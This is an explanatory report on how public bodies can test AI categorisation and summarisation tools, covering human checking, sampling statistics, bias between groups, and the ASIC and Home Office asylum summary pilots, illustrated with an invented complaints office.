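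Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the promise of a human check can then make a faulty tool seem acceptable and let the agency avoid responsibility for it. He proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

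This goes further than the experiments here, in which people caught most of the simpler errors. Green's proposal is still a good one for a contained pilot. The share of planted errors that specialists catch shows how much protection their checking gives, which can't be known just from the fact that they check every proposal.

### What specialists need

Above all, specialists need time to read each letter, because they can't find an omission in one they haven't read. The office should base its daily quota on how long unhurried checking takes in the first week, and reduce the number of letters in the pilot if a backlog builds up. Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to be a substitute for giving them time. In the emissions experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

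The original letter should fill most of the screen, with the proposal beside or below it. For a random tenth of letters, the software could hide the proposal until the specialist has chosen a category, then show it and let them reconsider. This would give the office the same person's judgement before and after seeing the proposal, and blind checks throughout the pilot.

Users of CAT valued in-person training, where trainers showed them how social researchers normally categorise text. One user also asked the Department for Transport to tell reviewers about the tool's known weaknesses, so that they could watch for them. The complaints office could show its specialists ten or twenty real errors from its run on past cases, including some that depend on a definition. It should also leave time for specialists to talk to each other, because CAT's users often wanted to ask a colleague before changing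 a theme, but two specialists labelling the same letter blind shouldn't compare notes until both have finished.

The choice of specialists can affect how accurately proposals are checked. About 1,200 participants in the emissions experiment had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical half were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also changed more correct figures. Staff who volunteer for an AI pilot are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so an office that relies on volunteers may get weaker checking than it expects. The pilot should include some staff who doubt the tool is a good idea.

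Those people also have to feel free to say so. If managers praise a high acceptance rate, or ask only the specialists who reject many proposals to explain themselves, staff will learn to accept. The office can use individual catch rates to improve training but should keep them out of performance reviews. When one specialist rejects far more proposals than the others, somebody should read a sample of those letters before assuming the specialist is the problem.

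## How many cases to check, including rare cases and differences between groups

Blind checks take a lot of specialists' time, and how many the office needs depends on what it wants to find out. About a hundred letters can show which subjects people write about, but several thousand may be too few to show whether the model works equally well for two groups of people.

### Seeing every theme at least once

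The easiest goal is to see each theme at least once, and the Department for Transport built its calculator for CAT around it. For 15 themes that each appear in 5% of responses, the calculator gives a figure of about 120 responses, based on a statistical model fitted to 200,000 simulated consultations.

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. If a theme appears in 5% of responses, a random response lacks it 95% of the time, and *n* random responses all lack it with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one can't be more than 15 times as high:

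chance of missing a theme ≤ 15 × 0.95ⁿ

For 120 responses this comes to about 3%, and it first drops below 5% at 112 responses. The number needed depends heavily on how common the rarest theme is. If each theme appeared in 2% of responses, the same formula gives 283 responses, and at 1% it gives 568. The department warns that its results are sensitive to the assumed theme frequency of 5%, and it tells reviewers to keep reading if they're still finding themes that CAT missed.

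Measuring how well a model assigns a theme takes more than one example of that theme. A theme found in 5% of responses would appear about six times in a sample of 120. The invented complaints office could measure overall accuracy fairly well with a blind check of 400 random letters. If the model chose the right category for 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But only about eight of the 400 letters would be urgent. If the model flagged four of them, its true recall for urgent letters could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 84%.

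### When a check finds no errors

With its first set of instructions, the model left 3,920 of the office's letters unflagged, including 40 urgent ones. In a silent run, staff would label all of these letters anyway, but in a live pilot the office needs a separate blind check to find the urgent ones the model missed. Suppose specialists read 300 randomly chosen unflagged letters and find nothing urgent.

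If a share *p* of the unflagged letters is urgent, the chance of finding none in *n* letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* checks without an error, the office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

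If specialists check 300 letters and find no urgent ones, the upper limit on the share missed is 1%. That is 39 of the 3,920 letters, almost as many as are actually missed. On average, specialists would find three urgent letters in a check of this size, but about 4% of the time they would find none.

A random check that finds no urgent letters is still useful evidence. With the second set of instructions, the model flagged 400 letters and left only four urgent ones among the other 3,600. A random check of 300 of those 3,600 would find none of the four about 71% of the time, so finding none makes the better model much more likely. It can't show that the number of missed letters is as low as four, though. Specialists would have to read about 1,900 of the unflagged letters to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the four.

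If specialists found one urgent letter among the 300 they checked, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 62 letters. The rule also assumes that the reader catches every error. If specialists caught only 60% of errors, as in the example with planted errors, reading 300 letters would be equivalent to reading about 180 perfectly. If they found no urgent letters, the limit would then be 1.7%, or 65 letters. The same arithmetic applies to weekly samples after the pilot, which are usually much smaller.

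### Sampling rare letters more heavily

Specialists who read unflagged letters at random spend nearly all their time on letters that aren't urgent. The office can use its checks better if it has some idea where the missed urgent letters are. Suppose a search for words like "bailiff", "eviction", "insulin" and "suicide" picks out 400 of the 3,920 unflagged letters, including 30 of the 40 missed urgent ones. The other ten are among the remaining 3,520.

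The office could check 100 of the 400 letters with these search words and 200 of the others. To estimate the total number of missed letters, it would have to weight each one found by the number of letters it represents. The specialists would read one in four letters with the search words, so each missed letter they found there would count as 4. They would read one in 17.6 of the others, so each missed letter there would count as 17.6. If they found seven missed letters with the search words and one without, the estimate would be 7 × 4 + 1 × 17.6, or about 46.

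Without the weights, finding eight urgent letters in 300 would suggest that 2.7% of all unflagged letters, or about 105, were urgent. That estimate is far too high because the specialists deliberately read more of the letters that were likely to be urgent.

| How specialists choose 300 letters | Missed letters found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 22 |
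| 100 with the search words, 200 without | 8 | 16 |
| 200 with the search words, 100 without | 15 | 19 |

The true total is 40, so even the best of these estimates is rough. Reading 200 letters that contain the search words finds the most examples, which helps if the office wants to rewrite its instructions. But the estimate is less precise than when reading 100, because each example found among the other letters then adds 35 to the estimated total.

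The office should also check letters that contain none of the search words, such as the one about the carer's parking permit, however good the word search seems.

The archive is another source of rare letters. With 200 urgent letters from closed cases, the office could measure a recall of 50% to within about 7 percentage points. It shouldn't calculate precision from a test set like this. With the first set of instructions, the model flags half of all urgent letters and about 1% of ordinary ones. In a test with 200 of each, it would flag about 100 urgent letters and two ordinary ones, for a precision of 98%. In the real mail, where ordinary letters outnumber urgent ones by 49 to 1, its precision is 50%. The recall figure may also be too high, because a letter is only marked as urgent in the archive if somebody noticed that it was.

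To estimate recall for a small subject category, specialists also have to check letters that the model put in other categories. In the earlier example, the model recognised only 30 of 100 letters about discrimination. Checking more of the letters it labelled "Discrimination" would measure precision better, but specialists would never see the 70 letters it put in the other nine categories.

### Combining specialist and model labels

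The office may also want to know how many letters belong in each category, for example to decide how many people each team needs. It has the model's labels for every letter and specialists' labels for a few hundred. Counting the model's labels could give the wrong totals, because the model may wrongly put more letters into a category than it wrongly leaves out, or the reverse. Counting only the specialists' labels avoids this problem but ignores most of the letters.

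Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to use both that doesn't depend on the model being accurate. To estimate a category's share of the mail, the office scores each label as 1 if it puts the letter in that category and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

estimated share = average model label on the unchecked letters + average of (specialist's label − model's label) on the checked letters

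Suppose specialists check 400 of 4,000 letters, chosen at random, and put 128 (32%) under "Delay". The model puts 112 (28%) of the same 400 there, which is 4 percentage points too low. If the model puts 30% of the 3,600 unchecked letters under "Delay", the office adds 4 points and estimates 34%.

The margin of error depends on how often the model and the specialists disagree. If the model missed 28 of the 128 letters and wrongly added 12 others, the margin is about 3.4 points either way, compared with 4.6 points from the specialists' labels alone. Without the model, specialists would have to check about 700 letters to get the same precision. Counting only the model's labels would give about 30%, with an apparent margin of 1.4 points. That margin leaves out the model's errors, so the range doesn't include 34%.

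*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) showed how misleading such narrow ranges can be. In a simulated study, the model's labels were 90% accurate and the researchers treated them as correct. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

Their own method, design-based supervised learning, makes a similar correction but also works when some letters are more likely to be checked than others. It divides each correction by the letter's chance of being checked, much like the weights in the example of missed urgent letters. The office has to know this chance for every letter, and it can never be zero.

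The gains in precision can be small. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 text classification tasks with 100 expert labels each. When the task was spotting misinformation, the model was 78% accurate, and the method reduced the typical error in the estimated share from 5.0 percentage points with expert labels alone to 4.3. On a task where the model was only 57% accurate, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9 points. They used an older model, and more accurate model labels would reduce the error more.

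An office can estimate in advance how much specialist labelling the model's labels will save. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), they reduce the number of specialist labels needed by a proportion of at most about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the specialists'. The reduction gets close to this limit only if there are many more unchecked letters than checked ones. In the example, R² is 0.59 for "Delay" but only 0.24 for the first version of the urgency flag, so the model's labels save the least work on the rare category, where specialists most need the help. If the model's labels are poor, a refinement called *PPI++* (2023) gives them less weight, so the estimate is no worse than one from specialist labels alone.

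These methods could use a blind check of a few hundred responses to correct the theme frequencies that CAT or Consult produces. They would give a complaints office a better estimate of its workload, but wouldn't help it find misrouted letters.

### Errors and the people who write

An overall error rate can also hide that the model makes more mistakes with letters from some groups than from others. This can happen even if the model isn't given people's ages or first languages, because people of different ages and backgrounds write differently.

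The Department for Transport used regression to test whether CAT's F1 against people's labels varied with respondents' age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. The data came from about 1,200 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each answered three questions, which gave 3,612 observations.

These characteristics explained almost none of the variation. CAT's scores were just under 3 percentage points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity participants than for White ones, a statistically significant difference. But when the researchers analysed the questions separately and looked at precision and recall, they found no consistent pattern. The department concludes that there was no evidence of systematic bias, but says it can't rule bias out. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that CAT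 was systematically less accurate for some groups, which appears to be a reporting mistake.

The result is less certain for the people most likely to have trouble writing to the government. Only seven participants had no formal qualifications and only eleven were 70 or older, too few to analyse. Everyone had enough English and computer skills to take part in paid online research. CAT's F1 was about 1 point lower for the 129 participants whose main language wasn't English, with a standard error of 2 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 points lower to 3 points higher.

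The test of Consult for the Department for Work and Pensions was much larger. The Incubator for AI compared responses from people who said they had a health condition or disability with responses from people who said they didn't.

| Disability or health condition | Responses where reviewers changed the themes | F1 | Responses marked "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27.0% | 0.819 | 4.41% |
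| No | 27.6% | 0.815 | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 25.8% | 0.808 | 5.80% |

The figures for disabled and non-disabled people are nearly identical, and the confidence intervals are narrow enough that the rates of changes are unlikely to differ by more than about 2 percentage points. This is much better evidence than a small study that fails to find a difference.

The comparison between groups has two weaknesses. Reviewers saw Consult's themes before making changes, so if they overlooked more errors in one group's responses, the table wouldn't show it. The question also grouped together people with very different conditions. Someone with a learning disability may write quite differently from someone with a bad back, and errors that affect only people with learning disabilities could be hidden by the group's average.

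People who preferred not to say were about a third more likely to have written something that no listed theme covered (5.8% compared with 4.4%). The evaluation treats this as unimportant because Cramér's V, a measure of the overall association, was only 0.02. But a small group has little influence on that measure, which covers all respondents together. The difference for this group is modest but worth investigating.

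Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that models' errors varied with the people whose words they were coding. The interviews asked Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh what they hoped for their eldest child. In the 2023 version of the study, they compared labels from GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models with those of trained sociologists. They tested 19 codes, such as religious aspirations or a low budget for education, and checked whether the errors were related to characteristics like refugee status, sex, education and income.

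For many of the codes, GPT-3.5's errors were related to characteristics of the people studied, such as whether they were refugees or hosts. Such errors could change a study's conclusions. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than their hosts did, but this difference disappeared in GPT-3.5's labels. The errors of small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels showed such a relationship in only one of the 19 codes, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

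The models also assigned most codes too often. The ratio of secular to religious aspirations was about 1.2 in the sociologists' coding and about 3 in GPT-3.5's.

The models are old, and newer ones may do better, though Ashwin and colleagues suspect the problem will persist. The task was also harder than sorting complaints, because the codes were subtle and the models were given machine translations of interviews with people whose circumstances are probably rare in the models' training data. But an office that receives translated letters, or letters from recent refugees, may have more in common with this study than with CAT's test on Prolific.

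The Department for Transport compared average accuracy across all themes, while Ashwin and colleagues looked at each code separately and at the direction of the errors. Suppose a model wrongly adds the label "Staff conduct" to 5% of men's letters and misses it on 5% of women's. Its accuracy would be the same for both groups, but the office would overestimate how often men complain about staff and underestimate how often women do. For each important category, an office should therefore compare the rates of missed labels and of wrongly added labels between groups.

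Ashwin and colleagues argue that researchers need expert labels to check for bias anyway, so it may be better to train a small classifier on them. That worked for them with almost 600 coded interviews, or roughly 7,400 question-and-answer pairs, but a small pilot won't usually produce that many labels.

### How many letters it takes to find a difference

Suppose the model puts 5% of letters from fluent English writers in the wrong category and 8% of letters from people who are still learning English. The second group's letters would go wrong 60% more often, so the office would want to know. The number of letters it has to check from each group is:

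*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real one. Chen and colleagues give this formula for comparing two groups without using a model's predictions. For error rates of 5% and 8%, it gives about 1,055 letters per group.

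| Error rates to tell apart | Letters needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% and 10% | 431 |
| 5% and 15% | 137 |

If 10% of the complaints office's letters came from people still learning English, the office would need 21 weeks to receive 1,055 of them. A random blind check of 400 letters would include about 40, giving the office roughly a 10% chance of detecting the difference. Checking 200 letters from each group instead would raise that chance to about 23%. Even if the office blind-checked all 4,000 letters, the chance would be under 60%.

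A small pilot that finds no difference between groups may be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the check of 400 found an error rate of 5% in both groups. The margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the true error rate for people learning English could still be more than twice as high. The office should publish that range with the finding, because "no evidence of bias" sounds much more reassuring without it. It should also choose the most important comparisons in advance. If it tested ten categories for each of six characteristics, it would expect about three significant differences by chance alone.

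The methods for combining labels don't help much here because they use the model's labels to predict the specialists' labels. The office now wants to predict the model's mistakes, and the model's labels don't show where those are.

Testing the model on pairs of letters can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. The office could take closed letters with agreed categories and ask somebody to rewrite each one in the kind of English a learner might use, keeping the facts the same. The model then sorts both versions. Because the two letters differ only in their language, the variation between cases largely cancels out. If the model got only the fluent version right for 4% of pairs and only the learner's version right for 1%, the error rates would differ by 3 points, as before. The office would need about 430 pairs to detect this difference. Specialists wouldn't have to label the letters again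 because the right category stays the same. The same pairs could also show whether the model summarises one version less faithfully.

This test depends on how realistic the rewritten letters are. Real learners make mistakes that a fluent writer wouldn't think to imitate, and they may leave out facts because they don't know the office needs them. Someone who helps people write to the government, such as an adviser at a refugee charity, would probably produce more realistic versions than the office's own staff.

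## Testing summaries and their effect on casework

Unlike a proposed category, a summary can be partly right, with five facts correct and a sixth wrong. An office has to test whether the summaries are accurate, and then whether they still save time once somebody has checked them.

### Four kinds of error

An omission leaves out something that matters, such as a mention of missed insulin in a complaint about a rude phone call. An invention adds something that isn't in the original. A distortion misstates something that the original does contain. If an asylum applicant tells an interviewer that the police came "in May, or maybe June", the summary may record only May. When a document later dates the visit to June, the applicant will seem to have contradicted himself.

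The fourth fault is a lost source reference. The statement in the summary may be true, but the reader can't tell where it came from. This hardly matters for a one-page letter, but a reader checking a single date from a fifty-page interview may have to search the whole transcript.

Each fault has a different remedy, so a single quality score doesn't help much. A clearer instruction about which facts to include may reduce omissions, though it will probably make the summaries longer. Requiring a quotation for each statement makes inventions easier to catch and restores the reference to the source, but it doesn't address omissions.

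### Listing the facts first

The fairest way to score a summary is to decide what it should contain before anyone sees it. A specialist first reads the letter and lists the facts that matter for handling it, marking a fact as critical if it could change what the office does or how soon. The specialist then reads the summary and marks each listed fact as present, absent or wrong. A specialist who saw the summary first would probably list the facts it included.

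The letter about the carer's parking permit is a useful test, because its summary looked accurate:

> The writer paid £45 on 3 March for a carer's parking permit, which has not arrived. She has phoned four times and says a member of staff was rude. The carer has had two fines and may stop coming after Friday.

A specialist's list might look like this:

| Fact in the letter | Critical | In the summary |
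|---|---|---|
| The permit bought on 3 March hasn't come | Yes | Present |
| The writer has rung four times | No | Present |
| A member of staff told the writer to stop wasting his time | Yes | Present |
| The carer has had two fines | No | Present |
| The carer looks after the writer's mother | Yes | Absent |
| The carer won't come after Friday unless the permit is sorted out | Yes | Present |

The summary contains five of the six facts, and three of the four critical ones. It never mentions the mother, so a reader could assume the writer needs care. Another specialist might mark the last fact as wrong, because "won't come" has become "may stop coming". The office needs a rule for such cases, for example that a change counts as wrong if it could affect what an official does next.

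The specialist can't use the list to find invented details, because it contains only facts from the letter. To find them, the specialist checks each statement in the summary against the letter. This summary has one invented detail. It calls the writer "she", but the letter doesn't indicate the writer's sex. The mistake is harmless here but easy to miss without a deliberate search.

If the summary gives references, the specialist should follow them and check that each cited passage supports the statement. The office should also set a maximum length, because a summary that copied the whole letter would get a perfect score for facts.

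Averages can mislead here, as they can for categories. If 100 summaries should each contain six facts and 30 facts are missing, the omission rate is 5%, whether those facts are missing from 30 people's summaries or from only five. The share of summaries with at least one critical fact absent or wrong is therefore a better basis for a success threshold. Even if specialists find no such summary among 100, the true share could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

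An office can also record omissions without failing the summary for them. Home Office staff now use a marking form to check summaries of asylum interviews. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that a low score for leaving out important facts isn't enough to fail a summary. It fails only if the checker scores it low for consistency or finds it useless for getting to know the case.

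### The Australian trial

In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, compared summaries of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry written by Meta's Llama2-70B with summaries written by people. Amazon Web Services ran the five-week trial.

Five ASIC employees scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The human summaries received 61 points out of 75 and the model's received 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial.

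iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the model scored highest on coherency and consistency, with 10 points out of 15. If every criterion carried 15 points, there were five criteria, and the model scored 25 out of 60 on the other four. Some of its summaries contained analysis that wasn't in the submission. Others missed the central point or emphasised minor ones.

ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the model's summary was bland but not misleading, but Amazon's draft report said some of the summaries contained misleading information. A total of 35 points is compatible with either view, whereas separate counts of omissions and inventions would have shown which was right.

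The assessors generally agreed that summaries like these could create more work, either because staff would have to check the facts or because the original presented the facts better. This was their opinion, not a measurement of time, but the worry is reasonable for any summary that people can't trust.

The trial is weak evidence about today's models. It used only five submissions, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, and the team spent just one week improving the model and its instructions. Newer results are better. Researchers reported later in 2024 that models adapted to medical text could outperform medical experts at summarising clinical records. In a Home Office pilot the same year, specialists accepted 91% of a model's summaries of asylum interviews. These tests used different documents and standards, so they don't measure how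 much models improved. The Australian design is still worth copying because the human summaries made it possible to judge whether 35 out of 75 was a good score for such difficult material.

### Summaries of men's and women's care records

A model can treat groups of people differently even when each summary it writes seems accurate. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this using the records of 617 older people from a London council. Social workers had described each person's needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman had a model rewrite each description with only the person's sex changed, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an otherwise identical Mr Smith. The study excluded texts where this wouldn't make sense, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and pairs that no longer matched in length.

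Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The two models from 2019 showed some differences between men and women. Of the two from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences, while Google's Gemma showed the most of all four.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
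| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" appears so often in summaries about women because Gemma tended to begin them with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while summaries about men began with the man's needs.

The gap in physical health terms is only about 5%, but some pairs of summaries differ a great deal. In one pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", which became "subsequent health complications" in the woman's summary. In another pair, an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman with the same record was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations.

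A social worker who saw only the woman's summary might reasonably put her lower in the queue. Rickman didn't test whether social workers would do this, so the study shows that the summaries differ, but not whether this affects the care people receive.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for one sex or omitted them for the other. Across all the summaries, only 18 medical terms appeared that weren't in the original. Rickman counts about 1.6 million chances for this to happen, by multiplying the 54 terms checked by the number of summaries, but most of those terms would never have come up. The rate per summary is more useful and still very low, at one invented term per 1,645 summaries. The differences therefore came mainly from omission. The check couldn't find other kinds of invention, such as a relative who doesn't exist.

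Language models choose words partly at random, so even an unbiased model would write two different summaries of the same record. Rickman dealt with this by producing many summaries and correcting for the number of comparisons. But the models were small, and results for one kind of document may not apply to another. Rickman cites a study of summaries based on Wikipedia in which Llama 3 had the greater gender bias. A later review, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, sensibly concludes that the choice of model matters. It also says Gemma recast women's physical problems as emotional ones, but this doesn't match the overall counts, in which Gemma used more mental health terms for men.

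The complaints office could run the same kind of test on closed letters, using one list of facts to score the summaries of both versions. For example, in 14 of 200 pairs, a critical fact might be missing only from the woman's summary, and in four, only from the man's. If the model had no bias, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A list of facts won't detect a change of tone, so somebody should also read a few dozen pairs side by side.

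### The Home Office asylum pilots

The UK Home Office has tested summaries in much more serious casework. Officials who decide asylum claims work from interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more, and they consult the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. In 2024 the department piloted one tool that summarised the interviews and another that searched the country notes and summarised what it found. It published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

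| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
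| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Each phase of the interview pilot lasted eight weeks and took place in the same two decision-making units. The policy search pilot used two other units. All participants logged information about their cases, and the evaluators interviewed 11 users of the summaries and 10 users of the search tool.

With policy search, decision-makers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users reported that the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries. By design, they still had to open the full country note. The two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases probably don't explain the time saved. The Home Office reports no such comparison for the interview summaries.

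In the interview pilot, both groups logged about three cases per person in each eight-week phase. In the search pilot, people with the tool logged fewer cases than people without it (5.4 each, compared with 7.1), although the tool was supposed to save them time. Some participants may not have logged everything, or the groups may have had different duties. Either way, the saving of 37 minutes per case isn't evidence that anyone decided more cases.

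The tool that saved the most time also wasn't the one staff liked most. With so few replies, the gap between 65% and 54% could be chance, but user satisfaction still isn't a reliable measure of time saved.

### What the 23 minutes rest on

A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that people took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary and about 49 minutes with one. These times are self-reported by participants who knew whether they had the tool, and someone who expects a tool to help may well remember the work as quicker than it was.

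The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and doesn't say that it assigned people to the groups at random. With 15 people in the comparison group, a few slow readers could account for much of the difference. If 12 of them took an hour per transcript and three took two hours, the average would be 72 minutes. Most of the group would then have been only 11 minutes slower than the people with summaries. Times from before the pilot would help rule this out, but the evaluation doesn't include any.

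Specialists also reviewed every summary before the decision-makers saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This was the right way to protect applicants, but it means the pilot tested the model together with the checkers. The Home Office calls them "technical specialists" but doesn't say whether they knew asylum casework.

The removals may even have exaggerated the time saved. The comparison group kept all its cases, while the other group apparently lost those that the model summarised badly, which could have been the longest interviews. If that 9% of transcripts took 150 minutes each to review, leaving them out would cut the average from 72 minutes to 64 even if the tool saved no time.

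Few people answered the survey on interview summaries. Of the 60 people with the tool in the first phase, 26 replied. In the second phase only six of 45 did, and the evaluators left those replies out. Twenty people (77%) felt that a summary helped them understand a case quickly, and six (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries. Critics of the tool have quoted the 23% figure without mentioning how few people it represents. Campbell, in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, also repeats a press report that half of the caseworkers received incorrect information. The evaluation has no figure for how many received incorrect information. The closest is that only 42% felt the summary gave them the right amount of information.

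The Home Office acknowledges several of these weaknesses, including the self-reporting and the choice of units. The Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce reviewed and agreed the methods, according to the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. A comparison group and a check of every summary were good choices for a first pilot, but the 23 minutes is not a reliable estimate of how much time a department would save.

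### The saving after checking

If the model writes 100 summaries and specialists reject nine, only 91 cases benefit. The average saving per summary is therefore:

net saving = 0.91 × 23 minutes − checking time = 20.9 minutes − checking time

A check that takes longer than about 21 minutes removes the gain. The Home Office doesn't report how long its checks took.

A specialist who read only the summary might need five minutes, but would find few omissions. Reading the transcript at the comparison group's pace would take 72 minutes, so each case would take 51 minutes longer overall instead of saving time. There may be quicker methods, such as including a page number for each statement in the summary. This would make the statements faster to confirm, but the specialist would still have to search the transcript for omissions.

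The office could check one summary in ten against the full transcript. This would take about seven minutes per summary on average, leaving a net saving of nearly 16 minutes. But if the model wrote 1,000 summaries and 90 were faulty, the checks would catch only about nine, and the other 81 or so would reach decision-makers. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that spot checks after the national roll-out suggest the error rate may also be higher in daily use than in the pilot.

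The calculation should also include rework. If one case in 100 needed ten extra hours of work because of a faulty summary, that would add an average of six minutes per case. With a ten-minute check, the net saving would then be about five minutes, less than a quarter of the original 23.

Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is slightly overstated, because some users described the summary as a refresher, and a decision-maker who already knows the outline of a case can probably read the transcript faster without skipping any of it. But the pilot's results can't show whether decision-makers read faster or read less. A second written answer from the Home Office confirms that decision-makers must read all the evidence, but they don't have to verify a summary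 against the transcript, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

The summary tool gave no page references, to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved very little time because of this. Adding references would help them, but it might also encourage people to read only the cited pages. An office could check for this by logging, with users' knowledge, which pages they open and for how long.

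### Whether the decisions were as good

The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality assessments. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups, and none of their reasons for failing a decision related to the tool. The department concludes that the summaries did not affect the quality of decisions.

It doesn't publish the sample size or the proportions. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, has since ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office may withhold further information about the evaluation. But the number of logged cases limits the result's precision. If reviewers had checked all of them and sustained 80% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 9 percentage points. With 50 decisions from each group, it would be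 about 16 points. The pilot could easily have missed a drop in quality that would affect thousands of people in a national system.

A reviewer may also fail to connect a bad decision with the summary. If an official overlooks a threat because the summary left it out, the reviewer will probably record that the official didn't consider all the evidence. To trace the error to the tool, the reviewer would need to compare the summary with the transcript and know which one the official relied on.

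Similar quality could mean that the decisions were equally poor. The borders inspector calculated that only 54% of asylum decisions reached the two higher quality bands in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62%. *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, an opinion blog post by therandomarchivist that summarises the inspector's report, gives both figures. Nobody could reconcile them, and a measure that varies by 8 points depending on who calculates it can't reliably detect a small effect of a new tool.

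The evaluators checked for over-reliance by interviewing users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. People are poor judges of this, and in the experiments with suggested labels, the suggestions had large effects on what people chose. A better test would use closed cases. Some officials would receive an accurate summary and others the same summary with one important fact removed, and each would then write down the main reasons for and against the claim. If the second group mentioned that fact much less often, the summaries would be influencing officials, whether or not they noticed.

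Appeals provide a more independent check on decisions, but an eight-week pilot will end long before a tribunal hears any of its cases. Asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average when the evaluation appeared, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. By the end of 2025, more than 80,000 people were waiting for an appeal, according to *UK*, a news update from ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations.

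Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals, because applicants don't appeal when the Home Office grants their claim. In 2025 a Home Office team reviewed 47 grants and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence, according to the same blog. That review wasn't about the summaries, but it illustrates how many doubtful decisions an office could miss if it counted only appeals. Reviewers should therefore sample both grants and refusals.

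### Time, rework and outcomes in a complaints office

The invented complaints office first needs to know who would use the summaries. A specialist who has just read a one-page complaint gains nothing from its summary, but people who pick up the case later might, such as the official who drafts the reply and the manager who signs it. If checking the summary adds three minutes and the official and the manager each save four, the office saves five minutes per letter, or about 333 hours over 4,000 letters. If both of them read the original anyway, the office loses the 200 hours spent on checking.

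The office couldn't tell from a specialist's log which of these had happened. It has to measure all the time people spend on a case from its arrival to the final reply, including time spent checking summaries and maintaining the software. Staff could record their time for only random samples of cases with and without summaries, ideally through the case management system rather than from memory.

Rework is easy to overlook because it often falls on another team. The office should count the letters that staff had to reroute, the replies that a manager sent back for missing a point, and the people who wrote again because the first reply didn't answer them. A tool that saves the triage team five minutes can easily add ten minutes to the drafting team's work. The two teams' managers could then disagree about whether the pilot worked, even if both reported their own figures correctly.

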